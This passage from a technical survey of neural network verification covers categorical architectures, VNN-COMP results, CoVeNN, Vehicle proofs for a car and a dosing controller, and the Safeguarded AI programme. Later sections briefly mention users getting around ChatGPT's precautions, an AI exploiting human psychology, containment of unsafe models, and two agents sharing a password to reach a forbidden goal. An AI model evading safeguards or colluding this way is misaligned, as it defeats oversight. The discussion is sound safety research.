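(x ⊙ y) ⊕ ((¬x ⊙ y) ⊙ (x ⊙ ¬y)).

Reordering the second part gives (x ⊙ ¬x) ⊙ (y ⊙ ¬y). Since x ⊙ ¬x is always 0, the second part is always 0, and a single neuron, ReLU(x + y − 1), can replace the network. As with N, interval analysis does not account for the fact that at most one of ReLU(y − x) and ReLU(x − y) is positive, so it gives the second part the range [0, 1].

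The theorem guarantees that a derivation exists but does not limit its length. Deciding equality is also no easier than verification in general, because proving that N(x) ≤ 1 on [−1, 1] is the same as proving that ReLU(N(x) − 1) equals 0 there. Rounding a trained network's weights to save memory usually changes its function slightly, so comparing the rounded network with the original requires an error bound instead of an equation.

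### Laws that hold for all weights

Equality of two given networks has to be proved again after every change to the weights. An architecture can avoid this by satisfying a law at every setting. For instance, the network

v · ReLU(wx) + v · ReLU(−wx)

computes v · |wx|, so changing the sign of x never changes its output, whatever v and w are. The architecture achieves this by using each weight twice.

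Geometric deep learning derives many architectures from symmetries in this way. Suppose a linear layer acts on an image with two pixels and has the weights p, q in its first row and r, s in its second. If swapping the input pixels must also swap the output pixels, then p = s and q = r, so training adjusts two numbers instead of four. On a larger grid, requiring the output to shift with the input gives a convolution. This kind of law is called equivariance and has the form f(g·x) = g·f(x), where g is a symmetry. If f₁ and f₂ are both equivariant, so is their composite, because f₂(f₁(g·x)) = f₂(g·f₁(x)) = g·f₂(f₁(x)).

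*Position* (Gavranović, Lessard and colleagues, 2024) proposes extending this idea to all architectures under the name categorical deep learning. Its main tool is the monad, a functor with additional structure that packages a set of operations with the laws they obey. For a group of symmetries G, the monad sends each set X to the set of pairs (g, x), with g in G and x in X. An algebra for the monad specifies how the operations act on particular data, here how each g moves each x. A homomorphism is a map between algebras that gives the same result whether it is applied before or after the operations, which for symmetries is exactly equivariance.

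The definition also covers operations that nobody can undo with another operation of the same kind, such as adding an element to the front of a list. A function f on lists respects this operation if

- f(empty list) = r₀
- f(h followed by t) = r₁(h, f(t))

for some starting value r₀ and some function r₁. With r₀ = 0 and r₁(h, s) = |h| + s, for example, f sends the list (3, −2) to 3 + (2 + 0) = 5. For any choice of r₀ and r₁, exactly one f satisfies both equations. If r₁ is a trainable network, f is a recurrent neural network, which applies the same cell to every element. Trees lead to recursive networks in the same way, and Mealy machines lead to recurrent networks that produce an output at every step.

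Gavranović and colleagues include weights by using Para, the construction that treats weights as extra inputs. They prove that the structure linking one cell's weights to those of the whole network is a comonoid, which provides the compatible ways to copy and discard values that weight sharing requires. Their evidence for the programme is that it recovers known architectures, and they report no experiments. They hope it will lead to verifiable AI, but they do not prove that any trained network is safe. The two equations for lists hold for every cell r₁, even one whose outputs are meaningless.

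### Architectures from the laws of logic

Nye (2025), in *Categorical Construction of Logically Verifiable Neural Architectures*, replaces symmetries with laws of logic. The construction has three steps:

1. Turn the logic into a Lawvere theory, a category whose objects are the numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on, and whose arrows from n to 1 are the expressions with n variables. Two expressions that the axioms equate become the same arrow.
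2. Assign a differentiable function with weights to each connective, such as "and". Each axiom becomes an equation that the weights must satisfy.
3. Build one layer per connective, join the layers as the logical expression prescribes, and train only among weights that satisfy the equations.

For Boolean logic, the connectives are

- x ∧ y: σ(β(x + y − 1.5))
- x ∨ y: σ(β(x + y − 0.5))
- ¬x: σ(β(1 − 2x))

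where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is the sigmoid function and β controls how sharply each gate switches. On the inputs 0 and 1 with β = 10, "and" is within 0.007 of the correct value and "not" is within 0.00005.

The gates satisfy the laws of logic only in the limit of infinite β, although the abstract describes violations as "mathematically impossible" for these networks. For example, when A = B = C = 1 and β = 10, the left side of the distributive law, A ∧ (B ∨ C) = (A ∧ B) ∨ (A ∧ C), is 0.9933 and the right side is more than 0.9999. Nye bounds such discrepancies by a quantity that shrinks exponentially with β but grows with depth. The bound uses β√2/4 as the Lipschitz constant of every gate, which is too small for "not", whose constant is β/2.

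Better weights cannot close the gap, because a sigmoid never outputs exactly 0, so ¬¬0 = 0 fails for all finite weights. Other continuous gates also fail if the laws must hold on the whole interval [0, 1]. Any continuous "not" on that interval has a value c with ¬c = c. Boolean logic requires c ∧ c = c and requires c ∧ ¬c to be false, so c must be false. The same argument with "or" shows that c must be true, which is a contradiction. Łukasiewicz logic avoids it by dropping the law c ∧ c = c. Its gates, which a ReLU network can compute exactly, still satisfy every Boolean law when the inputs are 0 or 1.

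Nye's proof pairs networks with models of one fixed logical theory, which is narrower than the one-to-one match between theories and architectures stated in the main theorem. It covers only "structurally logical" networks, which by definition have a layer for each connective and weights that satisfy the equations from the axioms. The proof turns a network into a model by taking the function of each layer, and turns a model into a network by building a layer from each function, so the two contain the same information in different notation. The theorem does not show that a network that behaves logically must have this form. With exact Boolean laws and sigmoid gates, both sides of the match are empty because no such networks exist.

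Nye acknowledges that a network built from a theory is not a universal approximator, because it can express only the functions that the theory's expressions define. For example, Boolean logic defines 16 functions of two inputs, and training cannot produce any others. Nye considers this restriction a benefit where verifiable reasoning matters most. But a network can obey every law of logic and still evaluate the wrong rule, such as "turn left if the intruder is on the left". Nye reports no experiments and leaves scaling to future work.

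### Architectures from loops on surfaces

*Functorial Neural Architectures from Higher Inductive Types* (Sargsyan, 2026) tests whether trained networks obey a law about composition. The network receives a word in the letters a and b and has to draw a closed curve. Each letter stands for a loop through a fixed base point, and the curve should follow the loops for the word's letters in order.

A higher inductive type describes a space of this kind by listing its base point, its loops and the surfaces across which one loop can slide into another. On a torus, for example, such a surface shows that ab and ba are equivalent. Sargsyan translates each item into part of an architecture:

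- Each letter gets a small network that draws one loop, starting and ending at the base point.
- The decoder draws a word by joining the loops of its letters.
- Each relation between loops gets a further network, which learns to deform one side of the relation into the other.

The first theorem is that D(w₁w₂) = D(w₁) ⊕ D(w₂), where D(w) is the curve for the word w and ⊕ now means joining curves. It holds for all weights and lengths because joining involves no learning. If the relations equate two words, their curves can be deformed into each other.

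According to a second theorem, no setting of the weights lets a decoder with softmax attention both satisfy this equation and give equivalent words the same output. The comparison is uneven, because this theorem requires strictly equal outputs, while the first allows a deformation. Joining loops also fails the stricter requirement, because on a torus the curves for ab and ba go round the two loops in different orders.

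The claim about all weights is also too strong. Attention gives every position a positive weight, but it passes on no information if its value matrix is zero. A decoder whose last layer always returns the base point satisfies both conditions trivially. The argument must also assume that attention mixes information between the parts of a word.

Sargsyan formalised part of the theory in Cubical Agda, a proof assistant suited to such spaces. The machine-checked results include the first theorem's equation for joined words and an abstract version of the second theorem that assumes the decoder mixes information. They do not include the step from softmax to mixing, or the Klein bottle's relation and its learned deformation.

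In the experiments, all decoders trained on words of at most two letters and then drew words of up to ten. The error is the average squared distance between nearby points of the drawn and correct curves, computed separately for each letter's segment. At ten letters, the best results were:

| Space | Relation | Decoders that join loops | Other decoders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Torus | ab = ba | 0.77 | 1.54 |
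| Two circles that touch | none | 0.054 | 0.297 |
| Klein bottle | bab⁻¹ = a⁻¹ | 0.82 | 1.76 |

On the two circles, the transformer's error was 0.537, and only 14% of its segments were nearer to the correct circle than to the wrong one. The decoder that joins loops got all of them right. Retraining the transformer for twice as long lowered its error only to 0.491.

The Klein bottle tests the learned deformation. For words that mix the letters, where the relation matters, adding the deformation reduced the error from 1.52 to 0.82. For words with every a before every b, it made almost no difference (0.84 against 0.82). This is good evidence that the improvement comes from the relation and not from the extra weights.

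Other results are less clear. On the torus, the main decoder that joins loops used only how often each letter occurred, so the test did not cover word order. The theory also predicts a constant error per segment, but on the two circles the error rose from 0.002 at two letters to 0.054 at ten, probably because the program reduces every curve to 64 points, which leaves about six per segment at ten letters. All three tasks are small, and their composition rules were known in advance.

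### Networks as models of a theory

*Presenting Neural Networks via Coherent Functors* (Pugh, Grundy and colleagues, 2026) describes an architecture by a theory in coherent logic, which builds statements with "and", "or" and "there exists". The models of the theory are the networks with that architecture. The paper proves that such a theory exists for every feed-forward architecture that uses floating-point numbers. Evaluating a network on all its inputs then corresponds to composing with a functor that preserves the logic.

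Further equations can fix a weight at a given value or force two weights to be equal. For the shape of N, suppose we fix the first layer's weights at 1 and −1 and all biases at 0, and force the second layer's two weights to share a value v. The models are then exactly the networks that compute v · |x|, up to rounding. Constraints of the same kind define convolutions and sparse layers.

Some of the other equations in this section hold in exact arithmetic but can fail with floating-point numbers. In standard double precision, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 and 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) differ in the last digit, so the Łukasiewicz axiom x ⊕ (y ⊕ z) = (x ⊕ y) ⊕ z fails. A proof by rewriting may therefore not apply exactly to the program that runs. Pugh and colleagues describe networks but do not give a method for proving their properties, and they leave training to future work.

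### A symmetric controller can still be unsafe

Laws such as symmetry and commutativity compare outputs with each other, whereas a safety limit compares an output with a fixed number or range. A network that obeys these laws can therefore still break a safety limit, depending on its weights. For example, the network v · |x| is symmetric for every v, but it stays below 1 on [−1, 1] only if v is less than 1.

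The aircraft controllers show the same difference. An engineer might require that mirroring the intruder's position mirror the turn, so that f(−x) = −f(x). The architecture

v · ReLU(wx) − v · ReLU(−wx)

computes vwx and obeys this law for all weights, including those of the unsafe controller, with which it turns towards the intruder.

A law can nevertheless reduce a numerical verifier's work. Once the verifier has proved that the mirrored controller turns right for every x > 0, the law implies that it turns left for every x < 0. More symmetries save more work. If neither the network nor the requirement depends on the order of the five inputs, the verifier only needs to check points whose coordinates are in increasing order, which make up 1/120 of the unit cube.

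## Working verifiers that divide the problem

Most numerical verifiers divide the inputs or the on-off patterns into cases but keep the network whole. Results from the annual competition VNN-COMP show the progress they have made with this approach. A few tools also split the network itself or separate it from the surrounding system.

### What verifiers do with a whole network

At VNN-COMP, the organisers run every tool on the same problems. Each problem consists of a network, a property and a time limit. A tool gains 10 points for a correct answer and loses 150 for an incorrect one. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report how 13 tools did on the 3,373 problems of the main track. These are the top four and a simple baseline:

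| Tool | Counterexamples | Proofs | Solved in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1,182 | 1,982 | 3,164 |
| Vibecheck | 1,161 | 1,947 | 3,108 |
| PyRAT | 1,093 | 1,586 | 2,679 |
| NeuralSAT | 998 | 1,639 | 2,637 |
| SuperSimple (baseline) | 1,007 | 544 | 1,551 |

The best tools use a graphics processor (GPU) to compute linear bounds and split the problem into cases when the bounds are too loose. SuperSimple, which never splits the problem, found most of the winner's counterexamples but only about a quarter as many proofs. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak built the runner-up, Vibecheck, in two months with the AI programming tool Claude Code.

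None of the tools' descriptions mentions category theory. Some of the problems involve several components, but their proposers joined the components beforehand. One benchmark connects an image generator to a second network that evaluates the images. Another merges a neural safety certificate, a controller and the process it controls into a single network, so the verifier gets no information about where each part begins.

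Networks trained to be robust can still be hard to verify. Konstantin Kaulen ran α,β-CROWN on 60,000 robustness problems for six such image classifiers, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per problem. The verifier ran out of time on 2,994 problems, including 14% of those for the hardest network.

### Cutting a network with CoVeNN

Verifying deep networks also exhausts memory. On a GPU with 24 gigabytes, the verifiers α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT handled residual networks (networks with connections that skip layers) of up to 9 blocks, but aborted at 12. *Compositional Neural Network Verification via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning* (Duong, Shriver and colleagues, 2025) introduced CoVeNN, which cuts the network into consecutive pieces and runs an existing verifier on one piece at a time. CoVeNN does not use category theory.

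Four preferences determine where CoVeNN cuts:

- at the input of a layer, because existing verifiers handle such pieces well
- where few values cross the cut, which in a residual network favours the gaps between blocks
- late in the network, because this makes the condition at the cut more precise
- so that each piece is as large as the verifier can handle, which keeps the number of pieces small

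The condition at each cut is a box, with one range per neuron. CoVeNN first computes a coarse box for the first piece's outputs, uses it as the input box of the second piece, and so on. If the last box is enough to prove the property, CoVeNN stops. Otherwise it tries to shrink the boxes.

To shrink a box, CoVeNN uses gradients to search for inputs that make each output of the piece as large or as small as possible. The values it finds form a smaller box, which probably misses some reachable values. CoVeNN then picks a box between the small one and the coarse one, and uses the verifier to try to prove that this box contains every reachable value. To save time, it does this only for the neurons with the widest ranges, 128 of them in the best setting.

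A failed proof is still useful. Suppose the proposed bound on an output Y is Y ≤ 5, but the verifier can only prove 5 − Y ≥ −2. Then Y ≤ 7, which is a valid bound and may be tighter than the coarse one. In an example by Duong and colleagues, two neurons cross the cut:

| | First neuron | Second neuron |
|---|---|---|
| Coarse bound | ±5 | ±10 |
| Values found by the search | ±2 | ±4 |
| Proposed bound | ±3 | ±5 |
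| Bound after correction | ±4 | ±7 |

The second piece does not meet the requirement on the coarse box, but it does on the corrected one. If the last piece still fails, CoVeNN starts another round, up to four, and returns "unknown" if the last piece still fails after the final round. It never returns a counterexample, because a violation may start from a point in a middle box that no input reaches.

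The soundness proof applies Hoare's sequencing rule at each cut and assumes that the underlying verifier is sound. The method is not complete, as the running example N shows. If we cut N between its layers, the coarse box on [−1, 1] is again the square with u and v in [0, 1]. The search finds u = 1 at x = 1 and v = 1 at x = −1, so its box is the same square. This leaves nothing to refine, so CoVeNN cannot prove N(x) ≤ 1 from this cut.

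Refinement can recover precision that the verifier lost inside a piece, but not the precision that any box loses at the cut by discarding relationships between neurons. ECLipsE can keep some of these relationships because it passes a matrix from layer to layer.

An older tool, Prophecy, uses patterns of active and inactive neurons as its middle conditions. Such patterns can express that u and v are never both positive, which would be enough for N. But according to Duong and colleagues, Prophecy works at a single layer chosen by hand, depends on training data and does not support residual networks.

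### Ninety-five problems out of 140

The evaluation used seven networks with 20 robustness properties each. Three are autoencoders, which compress an image and reconstruct it, and four are residual image classifiers. Each problem had a limit of one hour. The table shows how many of the 20 properties each method proved, with NeuralSAT as the verifier inside CoVeNN:

| Network | Layers | Neurons | α,β-CROWN | NeuralSAT | CoVeNN without refinement | CoVeNN |
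|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder, basic | 20 | 43,000 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 20 |
| Autoencoder, wide | 20 | 86,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 19 |
| Autoencoder, deep | 28 | 44,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Classifier, 6 blocks | 20 | 283,000 | 10 | 11 | 11 | 11 |
| Classifier, 12 blocks | 38 | 627,000 | 0 | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| Classifier, 18 blocks | 56 | 700,000 | 0 | 0 | 9 | 18 |
| Classifier, 36 blocks | 110 | 1,032,000 | 0 | 0 | 13 | 13 |
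| Total | | | 11 | 14 | 45 | 95 |

CoVeNN proved 95 properties, nearly seven times as many as the 14 proved by the better of the two ordinary verifiers. Cutting the networks into pieces, without refinement, was enough to prove 45. The largest classifier has 110 layers but needed only three pieces, and refinement made no difference there. On the deep autoencoder, refinement ran until the time limit on 15 of the 20 problems.

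The factor of seven depends heavily on the choice of networks. Duong and colleagues looked for problems that existing verifiers could not solve, and most of these networks needed more memory than the GPU had. In a separate test on classifiers with 3, 6 and 9 blocks, where every tool finished, CoVeNN and NeuralSAT proved the same number of properties. The evidence therefore suggests that CoVeNN can fit larger networks into memory, not that it is more precise in general.

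CoVeNN proved 59 properties when it used α,β-CROWN as its underlying verifier. Duong and colleagues attribute part of the difference to a layer type in the autoencoders that several of α,β-CROWN's optimisations do not support. They did not tune α,β-CROWN as its developers would have. No tool found a counterexample to any of the 140 properties, and 42 remained unsolved.

### From a specification to a theorem about a car

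Another way to divide a system is to separate the network from everything else. *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components* (2018) proposed assume-guarantee reasoning for this purpose and identified choosing suitable assumptions as the main difficulty. Vehicle, a language for specifying neural networks, lets an engineer write such an assumption once and use it for both the network and the rest of the system.

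Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice*, write a system as W(S(M)), where M is the network, S the ordinary software around it and W the physical world. To prove a safety property Φ of the system, they choose a specification ψ for the network and prove two statements:

- ψ(M)
- for every function f, if ψ(f), then Φ(W(S(f)))

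A network verifier proves the first statement, and an engineer proves the second in a proof assistant, a program that checks every step of a proof. The second statement covers every f, so retraining the network requires a new proof of only the first. Vehicle translates ψ into a loss function for training, queries for the verifier Marabou, and a file for one of four proof assistants: Agda, Rocq, Isabelle/HOL or Imandra. The method uses type theory and functional programming, but not category theory.

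One of the case studies is a car on a straight road in a crosswind. Let p be the car's distance from the middle of the road, v its sideways velocity, w the wind speed and s the latest sensor reading. At each step, the system computes

- w₁ = w + shift, where |shift| ≤ 1
- p₁ = p + v + w₁
- s₁ = p₁ + error, where |error| ≤ 0.25
- v₁ = v + c, where c is the network's output for the readings s₁ and s

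The goal is to prove that the car never leaves the road, which extends 3 units to each side. The specification ψ for the network is

if |s₁| ≤ 3.25 and |s| ≤ 3.25, then |c + 2s₁ − s| < 1.25.

The network's output has to stay within 1.25 of the simple controller −2s₁ + s. Marabou checks this for all readings in the given range. In the proof assistant, ψ then becomes an assumption about an otherwise unknown function.

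The rest is a proof by induction. One invariant that works is |p| ≤ 3, |s − p| ≤ 0.25 and |p + v + w| < 2. It holds at the start if the car is at rest in the middle of the road with no wind and a correct reading. Suppose it holds at some step.

1. The new position is p₁ = (p + v + w) + shift, so |p₁| < 2 + 1 = 3.
2. The new reading is within 0.25 of p₁ by the assumption about the sensor. Both readings are therefore within 3.25 of zero, and ψ applies.
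3. Since v + w₁ = p₁ − p, the new value of the third quantity is p₁ + v₁ + w₁ = 2p₁ − p + c. By ψ, c = −2s₁ + s + δ for some |δ| < 1.25. Substituting gives −2(s₁ − p₁) + (s − p) + δ, whose size is less than 0.5 + 0.25 + 1.25 = 2.

The invariant therefore holds at every step, and the car stays on the road forever. Daggitt and colleagues proved the theorem in all four proof assistants. Tools that analyse a network and its surroundings together can work without a separate ψ, but they rarely handle more than a few hundred steps.

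### When the process moves between decisions

A real car also moves between its controller's actions. Differential dynamic logic describes such systems with programs that contain differential equations as well as ordinary instructions. The formula [a]P means that P holds after every possible run of the program a. KeYmaera X is a theorem prover for this logic.

Suppose a vehicle d metres from an obstacle drives towards it at v m/s. It can brake at 5 m/s², so it needs v²/10 metres to stop. Once a second, its controller decides whether to brake or keep the speed constant. If it doesn't brake, the vehicle travels another v metres before the next decision. The vehicle can therefore always stop in time if the controller keeps the speed constant only when d ≥ v + v²/10, which is 20 metres at 10 m/s. A rule like this, which leaves the controller free to choose within safe limits, is called a control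 envelope.

KeYmaera X can prove the envelope safe for every controller that respects it. A network verifier then has to check only that, in a single pass, the network brakes whenever d is smaller than the limit. In 2024, Teuber and colleagues connected network verification to differential dynamic logic in this way. They used the verifier NCubeV, which accepts polynomial conditions such as the one with v², whereas most network verifiers accept only linear ones. The resulting guarantee holds for unlimited time, but Daggitt and colleagues point out that the two halves of the proof were in different tools and were joined on paper.

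Daggitt and colleagues did all of a continuous case study in Rocq except the network check. A network with five inputs and hidden layers of 128 and 64 neurons chooses doses of the antibiotic vancomycin. The drug's concentration rises after a dose and then decays. The specification ψ requires that the current concentration plus the peak from the new dose not exceed a limit. With the parameters in the exported file, a dose D adds at most about 0.0415D. If the concentration is 20 and the limit is 30, the network may choose a dose of at most about 240.

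The proof that ψ prevents an overdose takes about 1,200 lines and uses existing Rocq libraries for derivatives, limits and exponentials. The peak depends on exponentials that Marabou cannot handle exactly, so Vehicle uses fractions slightly above or below the true values. Rocq proves that these fractions are valid bounds.

### What the theorem takes on trust

The exported Rocq file declares the network as an unknown function and adds an axiom that it satisfies ψ, so Rocq does not check the network itself. For Agda and Rocq, Vehicle also stores a hash of the network file, which reveals whether the file has changed since the network was verified. Loading the whole network into a proof assistant would avoid the axiom, but Daggitt and colleagues consider this impractical. PyTorch has about 3,500 operators, while earlier formalisations of trained networks in proof assistants supported three.

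The final theorem therefore relies on Marabou and on Vehicle's compiler. The Rocq file printed for the car seems to contain a mismatch with Vehicle, although Daggitt and colleagues consider such mismatches unlikely because Vehicle's language is small. Before calling the network, the car's software rescales each reading x to (x + 4)/8, and the files for the other three proof assistants contain this formula. The Rocq file has x + 4/8, which equals x + 0.5. As printed, its axiom describes the network on inputs between −2.75 and 3.75, but the intended check covers only inputs between about 0.09 and 0.91.

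The medical example has a smaller discrepancy. Marabou has difficulty with strict inequalities, so Daggitt and colleagues adapted the specification. In the exported file, the dose must be greater than 0 for every permitted input, and less than 0.001 when the concentration is within 1% of the limit. If the concentration is already at the limit, any positive dose raises it above the limit. The excess is at most about 0.00004, but the safety theorem's hypothesis allows none.

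Verifiers also make mistakes. At VNN-COMP 2026, the organisers counted 94 results from NeuralSAT as incorrect or lacking a valid counterexample, 58 from nnenum and one from α,β-CROWN. A bug in the tool Agate produced 955 such results. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but a false claim that a property holds is detected only if another tool finds a counterexample. The tool SobolBox uses sampled outputs to claim that a property holds. Its developer describes these claims as unsound, but 204 of them counted as solved problems.

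A certificate lets others check a claim without trusting the verifier. For example, the triangle relaxation proves N(x) ≤ 1 on [−1, 1] by adding its upper bounds on u and v. The certificate consists of these two bounds and the multipliers 1 and 1, and a checker only has to multiply and add. When a verifier splits a problem into cases, the certificate is a tree with a list of bounds and multipliers for each case.

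If the checker calculates with exact fractions, rounding cannot affect it, so the verifier can search for the multipliers with fast, approximate arithmetic. Slightly wrong multipliers may make the check fail, but they cannot make it accept a false bound. Imandra already has a verified checker that can import proofs from Marabou, and Daggitt and colleagues suggest replacing Vehicle's axioms with such proofs. The VNN-COMP organisers name mandatory proofs as a long-term goal.

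A SAT solver can verify binarized networks, whose neurons have only two possible values, without any rounding. Yang, Tan and colleagues (2025) developed certified methods for this case in *Efficient Certified Reasoning for Binarized Neural Networks*.

### Real numbers and floating-point numbers

A proof that treats a network's arithmetic as exact may not apply to the program that runs. For example, the network ReLU(x + 10⁸) − 10⁸ returns x for every x in [0, 1] in real arithmetic. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, neighbouring numbers near 10⁸ are 8 apart, so x + 10⁸ rounds to 10⁸ and the output is 0. The program therefore violates the property that the output at x = 1 is at least 0.5, even though a proof in real arithmetic would correctly establish it.

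A verifier's own calculations also involve rounding, which is a separate problem. PyRAT is designed to keep its bounds valid despite this rounding when it runs on an ordinary processor, but that alone does not show that the network's program rounds the same way as the verifier's model of it.

Earlier editions of VNN-COMP accepted counterexamples that violated a constraint by up to a small tolerance, which can change the answer. For example, N(x) ≤ 1 holds on [−1, 1], but with an input tolerance of 0.0001, x = 1.00005 would count as a counterexample. Two tools could then give opposite answers and both be right under the rules.

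Since 2026, a counterexample's input must satisfy the constraints exactly. The organisers run the network on it with a fixed version of ONNX Runtime. If the output violates the property only within a tolerance of 0.0001, the tool still gets its points, but the result does not count against tools that claim to have proved the property. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that borderline cases still depend on the program that runs the network.

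When separate programs train, convert and verify a network, each has its own definition of what the network computes. *TorchLean* gives execution, differentiation and verification one shared semantics inside Lean, so a missing pair of brackets would change the network that runs and the network in the theorem in the same way. If other software runs the network after deployment, there are separate definitions again.

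### Which of these rules are certified compositions?

None of these tools uses category theory, but some of their rules have the same form as categorical ones:

| Method | Condition where the parts meet | Corresponding categorical rule |
|---|---|---|
| CoVeNN | A box between two pieces of the network | Composition of functions between sets with predicates |
| Vehicle, car example | The specification ψ of the controller | COMP |
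| Differential dynamic logic | A control envelope | COMP, but only at the moments of decision |

CoVeNN translates directly into categorical terms, and the translation shows that the soundness proof does not depend on boxes. Linear inequalities or activation patterns would be equally sound if the verifier could handle them. But the search and correction steps, which account for more than half of the solved problems, have no counterpart in the categorical rule.

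The car takes slightly more work. Its state is (w, p, v, s), and the three-part invariant is the predicate φ. The car outputs s and q = p + v + w, with the guarantee that |s| ≤ 3.25 and |q| < 2. The outer inputs are the wind shift and the sensor error. The network is part of the wiring, which computes the new reading s₁ = q + shift + error and sends the command c to the car. The car assumes that |c + 2s₁ − s| < 1.25, so ψ is exactly what the wiring's backward condition requires of the network. COMP, Capucci and Myers's rule for certified machines in a certified wiring, then gives the same theorem as the induction. COMP would have an advantage in larger systems, where the car's certificate could be reused in other wirings.

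Control envelopes fit less well. If we observe the braking vehicle only at its control decisions, we can treat it as a Moore machine and apply COMP, but the proof then doesn't cover the time between decisions. In the medical example, doses are 2 time units apart, and the concentration from each dose peaks about 0.25 units after it is given. A certificate that covered only the moments of dosing would miss every peak, so the guarantee has to include the peak explicitly, as ψ does.

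Using CoVeNN to prove ψ for a deep controller would combine the two kinds of division, but for the car, boxes alone would not be enough. ψ compares the command with the sensor readings, so the condition at the cut would have to cover the readings as well as the neurons. A box treats them as independent, so it would allow the neuron values for one pair of readings to occur with a completely different pair. The expression c + 2s₁ − s could then be more than 18 away from zero, while ψ requires it to be within 1.25. The verifier would have to either divide the readings into many small ranges first or use a middle condition that relates the neurons to the readings.

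## The argument that category theory will make AI systems verifiable

CoVeNN and Vehicle divide verification problems without category theory, but a £59 million British research programme relies on it. The programme is called Safeguarded AI, and its funder is the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). The case for its approach needs five premises, although ARIA does not list them in this form:

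1. The systems have interfaces at which short statements suffice.
2. The harms of concern can be stated at those interfaces.
3. Certificates for the parts are cheaper to find than one certificate for the whole.
4. Little precision is lost where the parts join.
5. A categorical formulation gives something that ordinary assume-guarantee tools lack.

Only the fifth premise is about category theory. The others would support any method that divides the problem.

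### World models, specifications and verifiers

The programme belongs to a wider family of proposals that Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, describe. A guaranteed safe system, in their definition, comes with three things:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings
- a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects
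- a verifier, which shows that the system meets the specification in the world model

The guarantee can be absolute, an upper bound on the probability of a violation, or an estimate of such a bound that becomes accurate with enough computation.

Dalrymple and colleagues argue that tests cannot provide this assurance. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, but users got around its precautions within a day of its release. A million safe miles in an autonomous car are evidence of safety only while conditions stay the same, and other drivers may become more aggressive once they get used to such cars.

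The world model is necessary because most harms happen outside the network. A verifier can check robustness without modeling the surroundings, because robustness concerns only the network's inputs and outputs. To check that a network driving a car never causes a collision, the verifier also needs a model of the brakes and the road, because a braking command prevents a collision only if both behave as expected.

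### Two readings and a command, or ten million numbers

Controllers often satisfy the first premise. The network in the crosswind car takes two sensor readings and outputs one command, and one inequality relating these three numbers is enough to keep the car on the road. Engineers decided what the numbers mean before training began.

Large language models are the best counterexample. Developers train all the layers together, and nobody decides in advance what the values between two layers should mean. If a model uses 10,000 numbers for each token (a word or part of a word), then for a text of 1,000 tokens, 10 million numbers pass from one layer to the next. A correct middle condition always exists, because the strongest postcondition is one, but it may have no short description.

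The outer interface of a language model is plain text, which is easier to read but no easier to specify. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ prompts of 100 tokens, and no short formula separates harmless answers from harmful ones. Dalrymple (2024) adds in *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's original thesis, that users can build programs that call a model repeatedly. Evaluations cover very few of these uses.

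Such a model may contain better interfaces. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that mechanistic interpretability, which tries to identify meaningful parts of a trained network, could help divide the model. But a description of a part can be used in a proof only if it holds for every permitted input, not just typical ones.

The other reply is to leave the language model unverified and use it to build something simpler. In *Alignment with Awakening*, a 2026 interview on The Cognitive Revolution podcast, Dalrymple compares unsafe AI to uranium, which is useful inside an engineered containment vessel. The contained model writes software and proves that the software meets a specification, and only the proven software leaves the container. This software may include neural networks, but only small ones that each do a single task.

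This reply keeps the premise but narrows the conclusion. The proof covers the software, not the model that wrote it, so an assistant that answers open-ended questions remains unverified. The premise is plausible for small controllers.

### Can we write down the harm?

A short statement at an interface is useful only if it rules out the harm. For the car, leaving the road means |p| > 3. The 2024 thesis is meant to cover much more general specifications. Its example requires that, with probability above 99.99%, the AI controller not harm anyone who would have been unharmed if it had done nothing. A verifier can use this specification only if someone has defined "harmed" in terms of the world model's states.

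Critics doubt that anyone can do this for the most serious risks. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds says that one class of proposals would require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. A commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, which defends the approach, asks how a specification could forbid an AI from exploiting human psychology.

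Even with a correct definition of harm, the model can differ from the world. The proof for the car assumes that the wind speed changes by at most 1 per step. If a gust changes it by 1.5, the proof is still valid but its assumption no longer holds, and the car's distance from the middle can come close to 3.5, which is off the road.

Dalrymple has two replies. One is that a world model need not predict everything. Nobody can forecast the weather 15 years ahead, but a model might still support a proof that the probability of three simultaneous hurricanes is below 1%. Such a proof only needs the model to include every possibility that matters, and the model may also include others that never occur. However, a very cautious model can make a safe system look unsafe.

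The other reply is to choose a property that is easier to prove. For example, one way to reduce the risk from a dangerous virus is to prove that a genetic sequence is harmless, which requires a great deal of biology. Another is to make protective masks in an automated factory, and proving that the factory makes nothing else doesn't require much biology. Dalrymple regards cyberattacks as the most promising case because, unlike other attacks, they are fundamentally possible to defend against.

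Programs can also check the assumptions during operation. For the car, a monitor could compare each change in the wind with the assumed limit. For the monitor to be useful, the car also needs a backup controller and enough room to recover. Another commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* likes this idea but thinks it would be pointless for anyone who really believed in the guarantee. That seems too strong, because the guarantee holds only under the assumptions that the monitor checks.

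The commenter who raised psychology also asked what share of valuable work would remain if developers used AI only for tasks with formally checkable, unique answers. Dalrymple estimates in the interview that such tasks generate about 5 to 12% of GDP. This is a rough personal estimate, but it comes from an advocate of the method and implies that most economic activity lies outside the method's strictest form.

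Some harms also appear only when components are combined. Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, proves that two agents may be able to reach a forbidden goal together even if neither can reach it alone. Suppose one agent can read a password and the other can delete records if it has the password. Neither can delete records alone, but together they can if the first agent shares the password.

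This does not refute assume-guarantee reasoning, because "cannot delete records alone" leaves out what the agent may receive from others and so is not a contract. The contract "never deletes records, assuming it never receives the password" composes with a guarantee that the first agent never shares the password. However, an engineer has to think of the password before writing either contract.

### Cheaper searches, but more things to search for

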